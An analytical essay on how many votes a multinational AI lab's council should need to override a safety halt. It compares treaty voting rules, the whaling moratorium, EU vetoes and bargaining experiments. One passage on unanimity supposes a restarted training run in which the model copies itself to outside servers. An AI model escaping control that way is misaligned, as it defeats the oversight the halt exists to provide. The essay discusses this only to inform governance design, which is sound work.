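The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default. A state that suspects a nuclear test can request an on-site inspection, but the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council (about 59%) vote for it. This means 22 members can prevent an inspection by withholding their votes.

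Suppose that 40% of the members on each council support an inspection, 40% oppose it and the rest abstain. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, but the nuclear one would not.

The test-ban treaty reverses its default once inspectors are at work. After they submit a progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all the Council's members votes to stop it. Drilling for samples needs a separate majority in favour. A lab's treaty could also set a different default for each step. For example, the safety authority might be able to pause a training run without a vote but need the council's approval to delete the model's weights, since no later vote could undo the deletion.

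None of these rules has a record either, because the treaty has not entered into force.

The same treaty bans nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, and governments can lift that ban in theory but probably never will. China wanted to keep the option of such explosions. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that an Iranian draft would have allowed them if four fifths of the member states agreed. Several governments were interested because they thought the condition would never be met and the clause would help China save face. The final text requires consensus at a review conference and again at an amendment conference to lift the ban. If a lab's treaty required unanimity to override a halt, the rule could similarly reassure a reluctant government that halts are reversible while leaving them almost impossible to reverse.

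### Reversed votes in trade and budget rules

The World Trade Organization reversed the default for adopting rulings in 1995. Under the earlier trade system, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. The European Community vetoed rulings against its banana import rules in 1993 and 1994. Members now adopt a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. In 1997 they adopted a new ruling against the Community's banana rules.

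Few precedents allow such a direct comparison, because the disputes were similar and the same party lost under both defaults. The change did not guarantee compliance, and the parties took more than another decade to settle. It also did not cover every decision, so a single member can still block appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

For a safety halt, reverse consensus means that an override must be unanimous. This rule would probably protect a halt less well than it protects a trade ruling. The country that wins a trade dispute has a strong reason to vote against rejecting the ruling. A halt may have no such defender on the council, because all nine governments may stand to profit from the project.

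The EU adopted a less extreme version for its budget rules. In November 2003, proposals to step up deficit proceedings against France and Germany failed to win the necessary qualified majority of finance ministers. Under a 2011 regulation, a sanction that the European Commission recommends against a euro-area country takes effect unless a qualified majority votes to reject it within ten days, a rule called reversed qualified majority. The equivalent in the model council is a halt that stands until six members vote to lift it.

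The new default did not make fines inevitable. In 2016, when Spain and Portugal faced fines over their deficits, the Commission recommended setting both at zero, and the ministers did not overturn the recommendation. When a council can rarely reverse a decision, governments have more reason to pressure whoever makes it. A joint lab with a strong default in favour of halting should expect its members to lobby the safety authority before it orders a halt. Fixed terms for the authority's leaders and a budget agreed years in advance would give the authority some protection from this pressure.

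### Thresholds that fall as a halt grows older

A treaty could also change the threshold over time. An override might take eight votes in the first three months of a halt, seven in the next three and five after that. A halt that lapses after 30 days unless six members vote to keep it has a similar effect, since four members can then end it by withholding their votes.

A threshold that falls over time limits what a holdout can demand. Suppose a mistaken halt costs eight governments a total of €50 million a month, and the ninth refuses to vote for an override. If the treaty requires unanimity for the project's remaining two years, the eight would gain from any concession that cost them less than €1.2 billion. If the threshold instead falls to eight votes after three months, they would pay at most €150 million at the start and €50 million after two months. The holdout can demand less each month,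 so it has a reason to settle early.

The same schedule gives a frivolous majority a reason to wait. Five governments that want a launch regardless of the danger cannot lift the halt in the first month, but in the seventh they can do it without persuading anyone else. They have little reason to study the evidence or compromise in the meantime, and if they are willing to wait, the high early threshold only delays the launch.

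In 1996 John Paul II changed the rules for electing popes so that, after more than thirty failed ballots, the cardinals could replace the usual two-thirds requirement with an absolute majority. A majority that favoured one candidate could therefore have held out until the threshold fell. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007, before any election had gone on that long.

A halt's age alone is a poor reason to make it easier to override. In the earlier calculation, with members who are right 70% of the time, one vote changes the odds by a factor of about 5.4. Lowering the threshold from seven votes to five is justified only if the case for lifting the halt has become roughly 30 times stronger. Greater harm from waiting could account for part of that, for example if a rival is about to overtake the lab. New evidence could account for more, but six months without any investigation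 would not produce any.

It would make more sense to lower the threshold after an event, such as when independent evaluators finish new tests, than on a fixed timetable. The concerned state would then have a reason to hand over its logs quickly, whereas under a timetable it could gain by stalling. The treaty would have to name the evaluators, or a way of choosing them, in advance. If the council had to vote on whether the tests were complete, a holdout could demand a concession for that vote instead.

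## Simple and qualified majorities

A simple majority is the fastest override rule. In the model council, five of the nine states can lift a halt, so the council can decide as soon as five governments agree, and no single member can delay the decision. The rule also treats both outcomes alike. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority voting is the only method that gives every voter the same weight, favours neither option in advance and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

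A simple majority favours neither option, which makes sense if ending a warranted halt is about as bad as leaving a mistaken one in place. If it is ten times as bad, the jury calculation gives a threshold of six votes. A more practical weakness is that the concerned state will presumably vote for its own project and then need only four allies.

### How to find four allies

A government that wants to override a halt can gain some allies without effort. If a rival outside the lab announces a stronger model, all nine governments hear the news on the same day, and several may decide that they can't accept the halt. As with shared profits, a higher threshold does little to prevent an override in this case.

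Members can also trade votes. Suppose the safety authority halts projects in five states in the same year, and each of the five thinks the other four halts are justified. If they agree to vote for all five overrides, all five projects restart, even though each state sincerely supports restarting only its own. Under a three-quarters rule the trade would need seven states, and seven are much less likely to want something from one another at the same time.

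Where neither fear nor a trade is enough, the concerned state can pay for votes, for example with aid, a research contract or a share of its own computing time. Suppose the other eight governments would want the equivalent of €10 million, €20 million and so on up to €80 million. With its own vote, the state needs four others to reach a threshold of five, which would cost at least €100 million. A threshold of six would cost €150 million and a threshold of seven €210 million. Raising the threshold from five to seven more than doubles the cost because each additional vote is more expensive than the last. That would deter a state with a modest project, but probably not one that expects billions from an early launch.

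### Aid and votes on the Security Council

Governments rarely admit to paying for votes, so researchers look for the payments in aid budgets. Much of this research is about the United Nations Security Council. It has five permanent members with vetoes and ten temporary members, which serve for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so even a permanent member needs support from temporary ones.

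Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the US aid developing countries received while on the UN Security Council with what the same countries received in other years between 1946 and 2001. They controlled for regional trends and for changes that affected every country in a given year. A seat raised a country's US aid by 59% on average, or about $16 million a year. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 150%.

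The effect in individual years differed greatly from the average. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest group, members got essentially no extra US aid. In the busiest, their aid rose by nearly 170%, though this figure is imprecise too. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead and can't know whether their term will coincide with a war, so the kind of country that wins a seat can't easily explain the difference.

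The timing also fits vote-buying. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country was elected to the Council, rose in the year of the election, and returned to roughly its old level within two years after the country left. If the extra aid came only because a seat drew attention to a poor country's needs, it should have lasted longer. Pressure can also include punishment, as when Yemen lost US aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

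In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) examined how the members voted, which Kuziemko and Werker had not done. They used a new dataset of 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. US aid rose by about 42% for temporary members that voted with the United States every time in a given year, but did not rise measurably for those that broke with it even once. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank followed a similar pattern, rising by about half for the loyal members, although for the World Bank the gap between loyal and disloyal members could be due to chance.

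Dreher and colleagues can't rule out that some unmeasured change made certain governments both friendlier to US positions and more likely to get aid. But the result holds after adjusting for how closely each country voted with the United States in the General Assembly. *Foreign aid funnel?* tested the link between Council membership and aid differently, by giving countries invented membership dates to see how often an equally strong link would appear by chance. It largely confirmed the earlier findings.

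*U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a case study of Yugoslavia's break-up, reports more mixed results. It found no evidence that the United States bought votes with bilateral aid, but some signs that it did so with multilateral aid. It also suggests that weaker members extracted payments by not revealing how they would vote. A government in a joint lab could likewise appear undecided about a halt until someone made it an offer.

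A joint lab's members would mostly be richer than the countries in these studies, and $16 million would not change a vote in Paris or Berlin. The lab itself could supply a larger inducement. Dreher and colleagues found that the United States rewarded friendly governments with its own aid and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where the favour was harder to trace. Both bodies formally approve loans by simple majority, so no country has a veto, but their managements shape proposals in advance to avoid US opposition. A powerful member of a lab might similarly get the management to offer a wavering government a datacentre or a larger share of computing time. The treaty could make this harder by freezing such decisions while an override vote is pending.

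A large majority for an override would not show that the votes were honest. The United States has reason to pay for more than the nine votes a UN Security Council resolution needs, because unanimous resolutions win more public support at home for the use of force. A concerned state might likewise want eight votes when five would be enough, to make the restart look uncontroversial.

### A halt behind a three-quarters rule

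The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up in 1946 to manage whale stocks, is the longest-running test of a qualified majority that protects a halt. It needs three quarters of the votes cast to change its binding rules, whether to ban whaling or permit it.

On 23 July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling from 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, all eight members with whaling industries except Spain voted against the ban. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982) reported that Japan, with Soviet backing, had warned days earlier that a ban would break up the commission. The 25 votes were 78% of those cast. If abstentions had counted towards the total, the share would have been 68% and the ban would have failed.

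Once the ban was in place, the threshold favoured keeping it, and both sides had a reason to recruit new members. Before 1982, anti-whaling governments had already encouraged countries without whaling industries to join. Japan later won the support of many small Caribbean, Pacific and African states, some of which received Japanese aid. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that aid was one way Japan gained support. His government denied buying votes. The commission had 38 members in 1982 and has 89 now.

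In June 2006 the pro-whaling side finally got a majority, when a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary" passed by 33 votes to 32, as Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. Lifting the ban would have taken three quarters of the votes, or 49 of the 65. The Australian senator Rachel Siewert put the requirement at 53, which is three quarters of a full meeting of about 70 members. In Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*, Siewert called the result a symbolic victory for Japan, which had lost all four votes that counted.

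The majority did not last. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have reopened commercial whaling, and lost by 27 votes to 41 with two abstentions, according to One Green Planet. Japan also wanted the commission to decide by simple majority, Digital Journal reported. Under that rule its package would still have failed, while its opponents' proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic would have passed. The sanctuary proposal won 39 votes to 25 at the same meeting and failed only because it needed a three-quarters majority.

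Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Norway never needed to leave, because the whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting in time. Norway and Iceland both hunt under formal objections to the ban on commercial whaling.

The ban is still in force. At the commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that included a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

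### What the threshold achieved and what exit cost

The three-quarters rule probably mattered most around 2006. In 2018 Japan would have lost under any of the usual thresholds. Even in 2006, a simple-majority rule might not have ended the ban, since Japan lost other votes at the same meeting and its opponents might have worked harder to win a binding vote. But under that rule, a one-vote margin at a single meeting could have reopened whaling worldwide, and the three-quarters threshold removed that risk. It may also have discouraged Japan from recruiting new allies, because it would have needed far more of them to reach three quarters than half.

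None of this shows that the ban was right. Japan maintains that some whale stocks have recovered enough to hunt. If Japan is right, the rule has kept a mistaken halt on those stocks in place for years.

Norway, Japan and Iceland caught 825 whales between them in 2023, according to ThePrint. Whalers killed tens of thousands a year in the early 1960s, but the ban explains only part of the decline. Commercial whaling was already shrinking by the 1970s because fewer whales were left, and some fleets had stopped before the vote, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). The commission also has no power to enforce its decisions.

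Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission removed a vote against the ban on commercial whaling, which made the ban formally safer. In 2024 the commission passed an EU resolution on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12, and Japan had no vote. The EU proposed it partly because of a "recent and significant expansion" of whaling by Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. However, Japan gave up its Antarctic hunt when it left and now whales only in its own waters.

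A member's exit could do much more damage to a joint lab than to a whaling ban. When one country ignores a whaling ban, the other members' restraint still saves most of the whales. If one country leaves a lab with the weights of a dangerous model and restarts the project at home, the halt may prevent nothing, even if eight other governments still observe it. A high threshold makes this worse in one respect, because a state with no hope of winning an override has more reason to leave. The lab would need physical control of the weights and the computers, and its treaty should not let a member opt out of a halt by objecting to it.

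### When the fractions make no difference

In a small council, some of the thresholds of two thirds, three quarters and four fifths round up to the same number of votes, and so give the same level of protection.

| Members | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
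| 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

With five members, majorities of two thirds, three quarters and four fifths all require four votes. With six, two thirds is no stricter than a simple majority, since both require four votes. If the seven countries behind the European EFAI lab formed a council with one vote each, three quarters and four fifths would both require six votes. If the European Commission took an eighth seat, three quarters would still require six votes, but four fifths would require seven.

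The model council has nine members, enough for each rule to require a different number of votes. Four fifths of nine is 7.2, so the four-fifths rule requires eight votes, and two members can block an override. In the jury calculation, the council lifts 46% of mistaken halts when seven votes are required, but only 20% when eight are required.

Because of rounding, the number of members needed to block an override can also change when a member joins or leaves. A two-thirds majority is six votes in a council of either nine or eight, so one departure from a council of nine reduces the blocking minority from four members to three. A four-fifths majority is eight votes in a council of either nine or ten, so adding a tenth member raises the blocking minority from two to three. Drafters who want to fix the size of the blocking minority could write it into the treaty, for example by requiring the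 votes of all members but two.

### Present, voting or all members

Which votes are counted can matter more than the fraction required. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a useful comparison because states fund it jointly and each have one vote on its council, regardless of how much they pay. Under CERN's (2023) rules of procedure, most decisions need only a simple majority of the states "represented and voting". Abstentions don't count, and the council can make decisions when a majority of the states entitled to vote are present.

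In the model council, five states would form a quorum under these rules, and three of them could outvote the other two. The concerned state would then need two allies instead of four, or only one if two of the five abstained. This is acceptable at CERN because its everyday decisions are rarely dangerous and its council can revisit them later. The threshold for an override should be based on all nine members, so that nobody can win by scheduling the vote when opponents are away.

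CERN uses a stricter count for larger matters. Starting a new programme of activities requires two thirds of all member states, as does appointing or dismissing the director-general. Admitting a member or amending the convention requires unanimity. The dismissal rule matters for a joint lab because, if six votes could replace the head of the safety authority while an override took eight, a council without the votes to override would replace the head and wait for the successor to lift the halt. Dismissal should therefore require at least as many votes as an override.

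The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses both ways of counting. In its Executive Council, the usual two thirds is a share of all 41 members, or 28 votes. The conference of all member states tries for consensus first and, if that fails, needs two thirds of those present and voting. In April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The votes in favour were 85% of those cast, or 64% if abstentions are included, but less than half of the full membership, so the suspension would have failed under the Executive Council's way of counting.

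Two thirds is thus an ordinary requirement for serious decisions, and a government could accept it for overrides without feeling singled out. Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, notes that international courts and commissions use majority rule, while bodies such as the IMF and the Security Council use various supermajorities. An override resembles both kinds of decision, because the council would be answering a factual question, as a court does, but its members would have a financial stake in the answer. That stake favours the higher threshold.

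### A veto shared by several members

One objection to a qualified majority is that it still lets a small group of governments block an override together, even though no single government can. In the model council, three governments can block an override under a three-quarters rule, and two can under a four-fifths rule. They could agree to withhold their votes and divide whatever concessions they extract.

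Governments can also hold out for concessions under a qualified majority, but this is harder when blocking a decision takes several governments than when one can do it alone. Suppose six governments want to lift a mistaken halt, seven votes are needed, and three governments are holding out. The six need only one more vote. Each holdout knows that if another settles first, its own vote will no longer be needed, so each has a reason to ask for less than the others. If one wants a datacentre, another may settle for a research institute, and the third for an earlier delivery of computing time. Under unanimity the six would need all three votes, so no holdout could undercut another.

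The holdouts stop competing if they want the same thing and can trust one another. Three neighbouring states that would all benefit from a single datacentre could refuse any separate offer. Long-standing blocs are also more dangerous than coalitions that form for one vote. At the whaling commission, opponents of the South Atlantic sanctuary have repeatedly voted it down since 2001. Stanway reported in *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* that the 2024 count was 40 to 14. That was 74% of the votes cast, just under the required 75%, so the sanctuary would have passed if one opponent had abstained. It failed again in 2026.

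Those governments were blocking a new protection. In a lab where halts stand until the council lifts them, a similar bloc would be keeping a protection in place. If the halt was warranted, the bloc's motives would do no harm unless somebody met its demands in exchange for lifting the halt. The joint veto is harmful when the halt was a mistake, and more so at higher thresholds, because smaller blocs can then prevent an override and are easier to hold together. Two governments can agree on a common demand more easily than four, the number needed to block an override under a two-thirds rule.

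## Unanimity and the member that withholds its vote

Under unanimity, an override needs the vote of every member of the model council, including one that would hardly use the halted model and the one that an accident would harm most.

### The argument for a veto

The usual argument for unanimity is that a later vote can't undo some mistakes. A council that keeps a halt by mistake can lift it next month, having lost only time. But if it restarts a training run by mistake and the model copies itself to outside servers, voting again won't bring the copies back. It therefore makes sense to require near certainty before a restart.

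A wrongful override does permanent harm in some cases but not in others. If the halt concerned a weather model, for example, the lab could stop it again within the hour. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a less careful rival finishes first. Even when a wrongful override would be very harmful, a high threshold short of unanimity may be enough. In the jury calculation, all nine votes were needed only when a wrongful override was hundreds of times as bad as wrongly continuing the halt.

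The next premise, based on consent, is that no state should have to bear a catastrophic risk that it refused. The other members could repay a government for money it lost in a budget vote, but they could not make up for citizens who might die if they outvoted it on a dangerous model. The same principle can also count against a veto. If the halted model finds security flaws in hospitals and power grids, one government's refusal to lift the halt leaves the other eight exposed to attacks they wanted to prevent.

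States join more readily if nobody can outvote them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, lists easier recruitment and high compliance as the strengths of unanimity, and slow decisions as its weakness. It cites a dataset of about 300 organisations in which small and security-related ones were more likely to require unanimity. A joint AI lab would probably be both. ITER, the fusion project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, requires unanimity to set its budget and elect its director-general.

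A veto could also deter some states from joining. A government contributing several billion euros may not want a partner contributing fifty million to be able to keep its project halted.

### When decisions have to enforce themselves

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) formalizes the compliance point by analyzing which voting rule is best when no court can make an outvoted government comply. In the model, a proposed action works only if every member takes part. Some members would gain from it and others would lose, and each knows only its own position.

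Suppose each supporter gains 10 and each opponent loses 15. With six supporters among nine members, acting produces a total gain of 60 − 45 = 15. With five, it produces a loss of 10. If a court could enforce the vote, the best threshold would therefore be six.

Without a court, an outvoted government can save itself 15 by refusing to take part. Its punishment is that the others stop cooperating with it in future. It complies only if

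15 ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U

where U is the average gain a member expects from each future decision, and δ, the discount factor, is how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. δ is high when governments are patient and stable and the council votes often.

If every member is equally likely to support or oppose any given action, U is 0.73 under a six-vote threshold, and governments comply only if δ is at least 0.95. Raising the threshold to seven makes compliance harder because an outvoted government still saves 15 by refusing, but the council acts less often, so U falls to 0.46 and δ must be at least 0.97. Under unanimity, no government is ever outvoted, so the compliance problem disappears, but U drops to 0.02. The best rule is therefore either the threshold a court would enforce or unanimity.

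How far this applies to an override depends on who could stop a restarted project. If one country hosts the datacentre and the other eight only vote, an outvoted government can withhold little except money. But Forethought proposes giving every founding member a kill switch. An outvoted government could then end the training run on its own, so the lab would in effect need unanimity, whatever threshold its treaty specified.

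Maggi and Morelli also found that, for a middle range of discount factors, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for technical ones. This is another reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of halt. Members with similar interests are better able to use majority rule, because they gain more from working together and so have more to lose by defecting.

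Payments between governments can persuade an outvoted member to comply, but a government that favours an action may then be tempted to vote against it in the hope of compensation.

### What the last vote is worth

Suppose the safety authority has mistakenly halted a drug-discovery model, and everyone expects new tests to clear it in 200 days. Until then, the halt costs each of the nine states €0.5 million a day. One state privately agrees that the halt is a mistake, but it votes against the override and asks for a research campus that would cost the other eight €240 million.

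If the eight refuse and wait for the tests, they lose €4 million a day, or €800 million in all, so paying for the campus would save them €560 million. The holdout could have asked for far more, because the eight would be better off paying anything less than €800 million. If a rival's launch doubles the daily cost of the halt, that limit rises to €1.6 billion, although the holdout has contributed nothing more.

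Holding out also costs this government €0.5 million a day, so the others may refuse its demands and expect it to give in. A member with no stake in drug discovery could wait the full 200 days at no cost, so the members that care least about a project are best placed to block it to win concessions.

A successful demand also gives other governments a reason to make one. If the willing governments pay one holdout in advance and another then refuses, they have spent the money and the halt is still in place. The last government to agree can ask for nearly the whole remaining cost of the halt, so nobody wants to settle early. The willing governments can protect themselves by paying only if the override passes, but then they have to satisfy every demand at once. In the example, each holdout wants its own €240 million campus:

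| Governments holding out | Most the others would pay | Total demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €800 million | €240 million |
| 2 | €700 million | €480 million |
| 3 | €600 million | €720 million |

If three governments hold out, there is no deal unless at least one of them asks for less. Without a deal, the model stays halted even though all nine governments think it is safe.

A government that withholds its vote to extract concessions will also claim to be worried about safety, so the governments willing to override the halt have to guess whether a refusal is sincere. They may ignore a real warning if they assume it is a bluff, but offering a concession teaches the next government to express doubts in order to get one too.

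The clearest sign of hostage-taking is that a member changes its vote after a payment, with no new evidence about the model. Even that isn't conclusive, because the country that hosts the datacentre might honestly fear an accident and drop its objection once the others pay for a stronger containment system.

### Delay in the laboratory

Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to make people bargain harder, because each member can hold up the whole group. Miller and Vanberg (2013) tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* and found that people were more likely to reject offers under unanimity. In groups of three, 48 Oxford students bargained over how to split £20. Each round, the group voted on one member's proposal, which needed two votes to pass under majority rule or all three under unanimity. If it failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again.

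In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap exists because three votes are harder to get than two, but individuals also behaved differently. Miller and Vanberg found that players rejected 64% of offers of about 30% of the money under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Such offers were roughly what a player could, in theory, expect by waiting. For better offers, the voting rule made no difference.

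Under majority rule, a player who refuses risks getting nothing. In the last ten of the fifteen games, more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals left one player out entirely. Unanimity removes that risk. In the few groups that went to a second round after a refusal, players who had rejected an average of 28% were offered 32%. Because the refusal had shrunk the total by £2, the offer rose only from £5.60 to about £5.76.

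The same experiment supports the argument for a veto. Under unanimity almost every proposal gave all three players at least 30%.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), a follow-up with 101 participants, compared groups of three and seven and halved the money after each failure. In groups of three, 88% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 74% under unanimity. In groups of seven, 75% passed under majority rule and 67% under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock had predicted that unanimity would cause more trouble as groups grew, but the gap between the two rules did not widen. The overall effect of unanimity was less certain here, reaching significance only at the 10% level once the analysis allowed for differences between sessions.

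These players could not talk to one another. Discussion might help, but it also takes time. In the experiment reported in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk raised the chance that the bargaining would collapse, yet groups under unanimity still talked longer.

None of the players had any reason to think agreeing might be dangerous. When people are dividing a shrinking sum, delay just leaves them less to share, but a council that waits may get better test results. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo that majority rule can make groups agree too soon, when waiting would have left them more to share. The experiments are good evidence that unanimity slows decisions, but they can't show how much of that delay would be harmful in a lab.

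### The trade court with no judges

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body hears appeals against trade rulings. Members appoint its seven judges by consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. All seven seats are now empty, and the EU dates the loss of guaranteed access to a binding appeal to 11 December 2019 in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

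On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States again declined, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It argues that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and in October it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) adds that these practices did real harm to US interests and that the proposal would restore the conditions that led to them.

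The US block on appointments to the Appellate Body looks more like a sincere objection than an attempt to extract concessions on something else. The complaint is detailed, concerns the court itself, and has outlasted several changes of government. But the empty court is also useful to the United States. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February the US blocked the appointments for the 95th time and, at the same meeting, appealed a ruling against its own tax credits to the body that cannot hear the case. After nearly a decade of US speeches, outsiders still can't tell how far the US position rests on legal principle rather than advantage.

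For a joint lab, the greater worry is how the head of the safety authority is appointed. If the appointment requires a unanimous vote, as it does for ITER's director-general, a government that dislikes halts could wait for the head's term to end and then veto every successor. It would not need to win an override, because nobody would be left to order a halt. The treaty could prevent this by keeping the head in office until the council agrees on a replacement.

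### Hungary and the €90 billion loan

Hungary's vetoes in the EU fit the definition of hostage-taking better. In late January 2026, a Russian strike on a pumping station in Ukraine cut off Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary then blocked both a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine and a new package of sanctions against Russia, and Slovakia also opposed the sanctions. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) reports that oil transit resumed on 22 April and that EU ambassadors approved both measures the same day. It calls the resumption of oil transit the direct reason Hungary dropped its veto on the loan.

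Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister for 16 years, had lost an election that month, which may have made a settlement easier.

The other governments had already tried to work around Hungary by setting up the loan through enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets some EU members go ahead without the rest. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia stayed out, and EEAS's *Council agrees position on legal framework* notes that the loan would not affect their budget contributions. But the EU budget had to guarantee the loan. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains that the loan needed only a qualified majority, while the budget amendment for the guarantee needed unanimity. Hungary could therefore still block the loan, even though it was not taking part.

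The sanctions came only about two months late. Governments had planned to announce them in February, on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, according to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026). The first loan payment slipped from early in the second quarter to late May or June. A two-month delay to a restart might lose a lab its lead over a rival, or it might do little harm.

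The workaround would be much more dangerous in a lab. Twenty-four governments can lend money without the other three, and WTO members that want appeals can agree to use arbitration among themselves. But if eight members of a lab responded to a veto by restarting the halted model in their own project, they would defeat the halt, just as a single member would if it left with the weights.

### Eleven governments against the veto

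In September 2026 eleven EU countries wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, calling for limits on vetoes in foreign policy. They warned that without changes "we will have legitimacy but no strength". Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* lists the countries as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

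They had more than Orbán in mind. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026) reports that Hungary's new government under Péter Magyar had also held up Ukraine's progress towards membership. In the week before the letter, Slovenia blocked a joint statement criticising Israeli settlement building.

Under the letter's proposals, governments would abstain more often, raise concerns early and stop linking unrelated issues. They could also use existing treaty clauses to switch to qualified majority voting. Bion, in *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties*, reports that Šefčovič, a European commissioner, had recommended the same clauses in May. But activating them requires a unanimous vote. In *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union*, Duff (2026) expects the Commission to plead for more abstention but thinks this will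 not be enough.

Maggi and Morelli's model predicts that organisations will move from unanimity to majority rule and never back. The EU has done so in many areas, but ending unanimity in the others requires unanimous agreement. A lab that wanted to start with unanimity and relax it later would have to write the change into the original treaty, for example by lowering the threshold to eight votes after five years unless the members unanimously decide to keep it at nine.

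### Why small states defend it

Euractiv reports that small EU countries dislike the campaign against unanimity because they see unanimity as a possible lifeline. A large state that loses a vote can withhold money, threaten to leave or put pressure on its neighbours, but a small state has few such options, and without a veto the large states may have no reason to consult it. In a lab funded mostly by one or two rich members, the veto might be the only thing that makes them explain a restart to the others.

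Small states are divided. Luxembourg, Denmark and Finland signed the letter. A veto can also expose a small government to pressure, since everyone knows whose vote is missing. The other 26 members have vetoes too, and any of them could block something a small state badly needs.

A narrower right would give a small state some of the same protection. The treaty could let each government refuse a restart on its own territory and leave the council to decide whether the project may restart elsewhere. This would protect a host country from local dangers, such as a fire or an attack on the datacentre, but would do little against a model that can spread over the internet.

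### Abstaining without blocking

Under plain unanimity, a government with mild doubts has to choose between approving an override and blocking it. Some will vote yes against their own evidence, as the jury models predict. The EU's "constructive abstention" lets a government decline to support a decision without blocking it or having to apply it. In a 2015 World Economic Forum article, the economists Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe found strong support for this rule over plain unanimity.

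Suppose an override needs five votes in favour and no veto. When a halt is mistaken, each government has a 70% chance of voting to lift it, a 25% chance of abstaining because of mild doubts, and a 5% chance of vetoing because it is convinced the halt is right. The council then lifts 59% of mistaken halts, compared with 4% if the doubters had to vote no. When a halt is warranted, suppose each government has a 30% chance of voting to lift it, a 40% chance of abstaining and a 30% chance of vetoing. The council then lifts 1.3% of warranted halts. If half of all halts are mistaken, and wrongly continuing a halt counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly lifting one as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.27, compared with 0.48 under plain unanimity with sincere voting and 0.26 with a six-vote threshold.

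The invented percentages are based on the assumption that governments veto mostly when they have strong evidence. A government that wants a campus will veto without it, so the rule helps when a member has honest doubts but does not stop a member from using its veto to bargain. An EU country that abstains can also stay out of the action, whereas a lab member that abstains on a dangerous model faces the same danger as everyone else.

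### All members but one

Under unanimity minus one, the model council needs eight votes, so the government that wanted a campus can't demand one in return for its vote, because the other eight members can act without it. If two members hold out, the other seven need only one of them, and the two would have to compete to offer that vote, as under any qualified majority. Economists have studied a wider family of these rules, in which a proposal fails only if a set number of members veto it. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018), each problem the economists considered has an efficient rule of this kind.

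The EU cases suggest that requiring all votes but one helps only when a single member objects. Hungary alone held up the loan, so this rule would probably have released it. The sanctions would still have failed, because Slovakia depended on the same pipeline and also opposed them.

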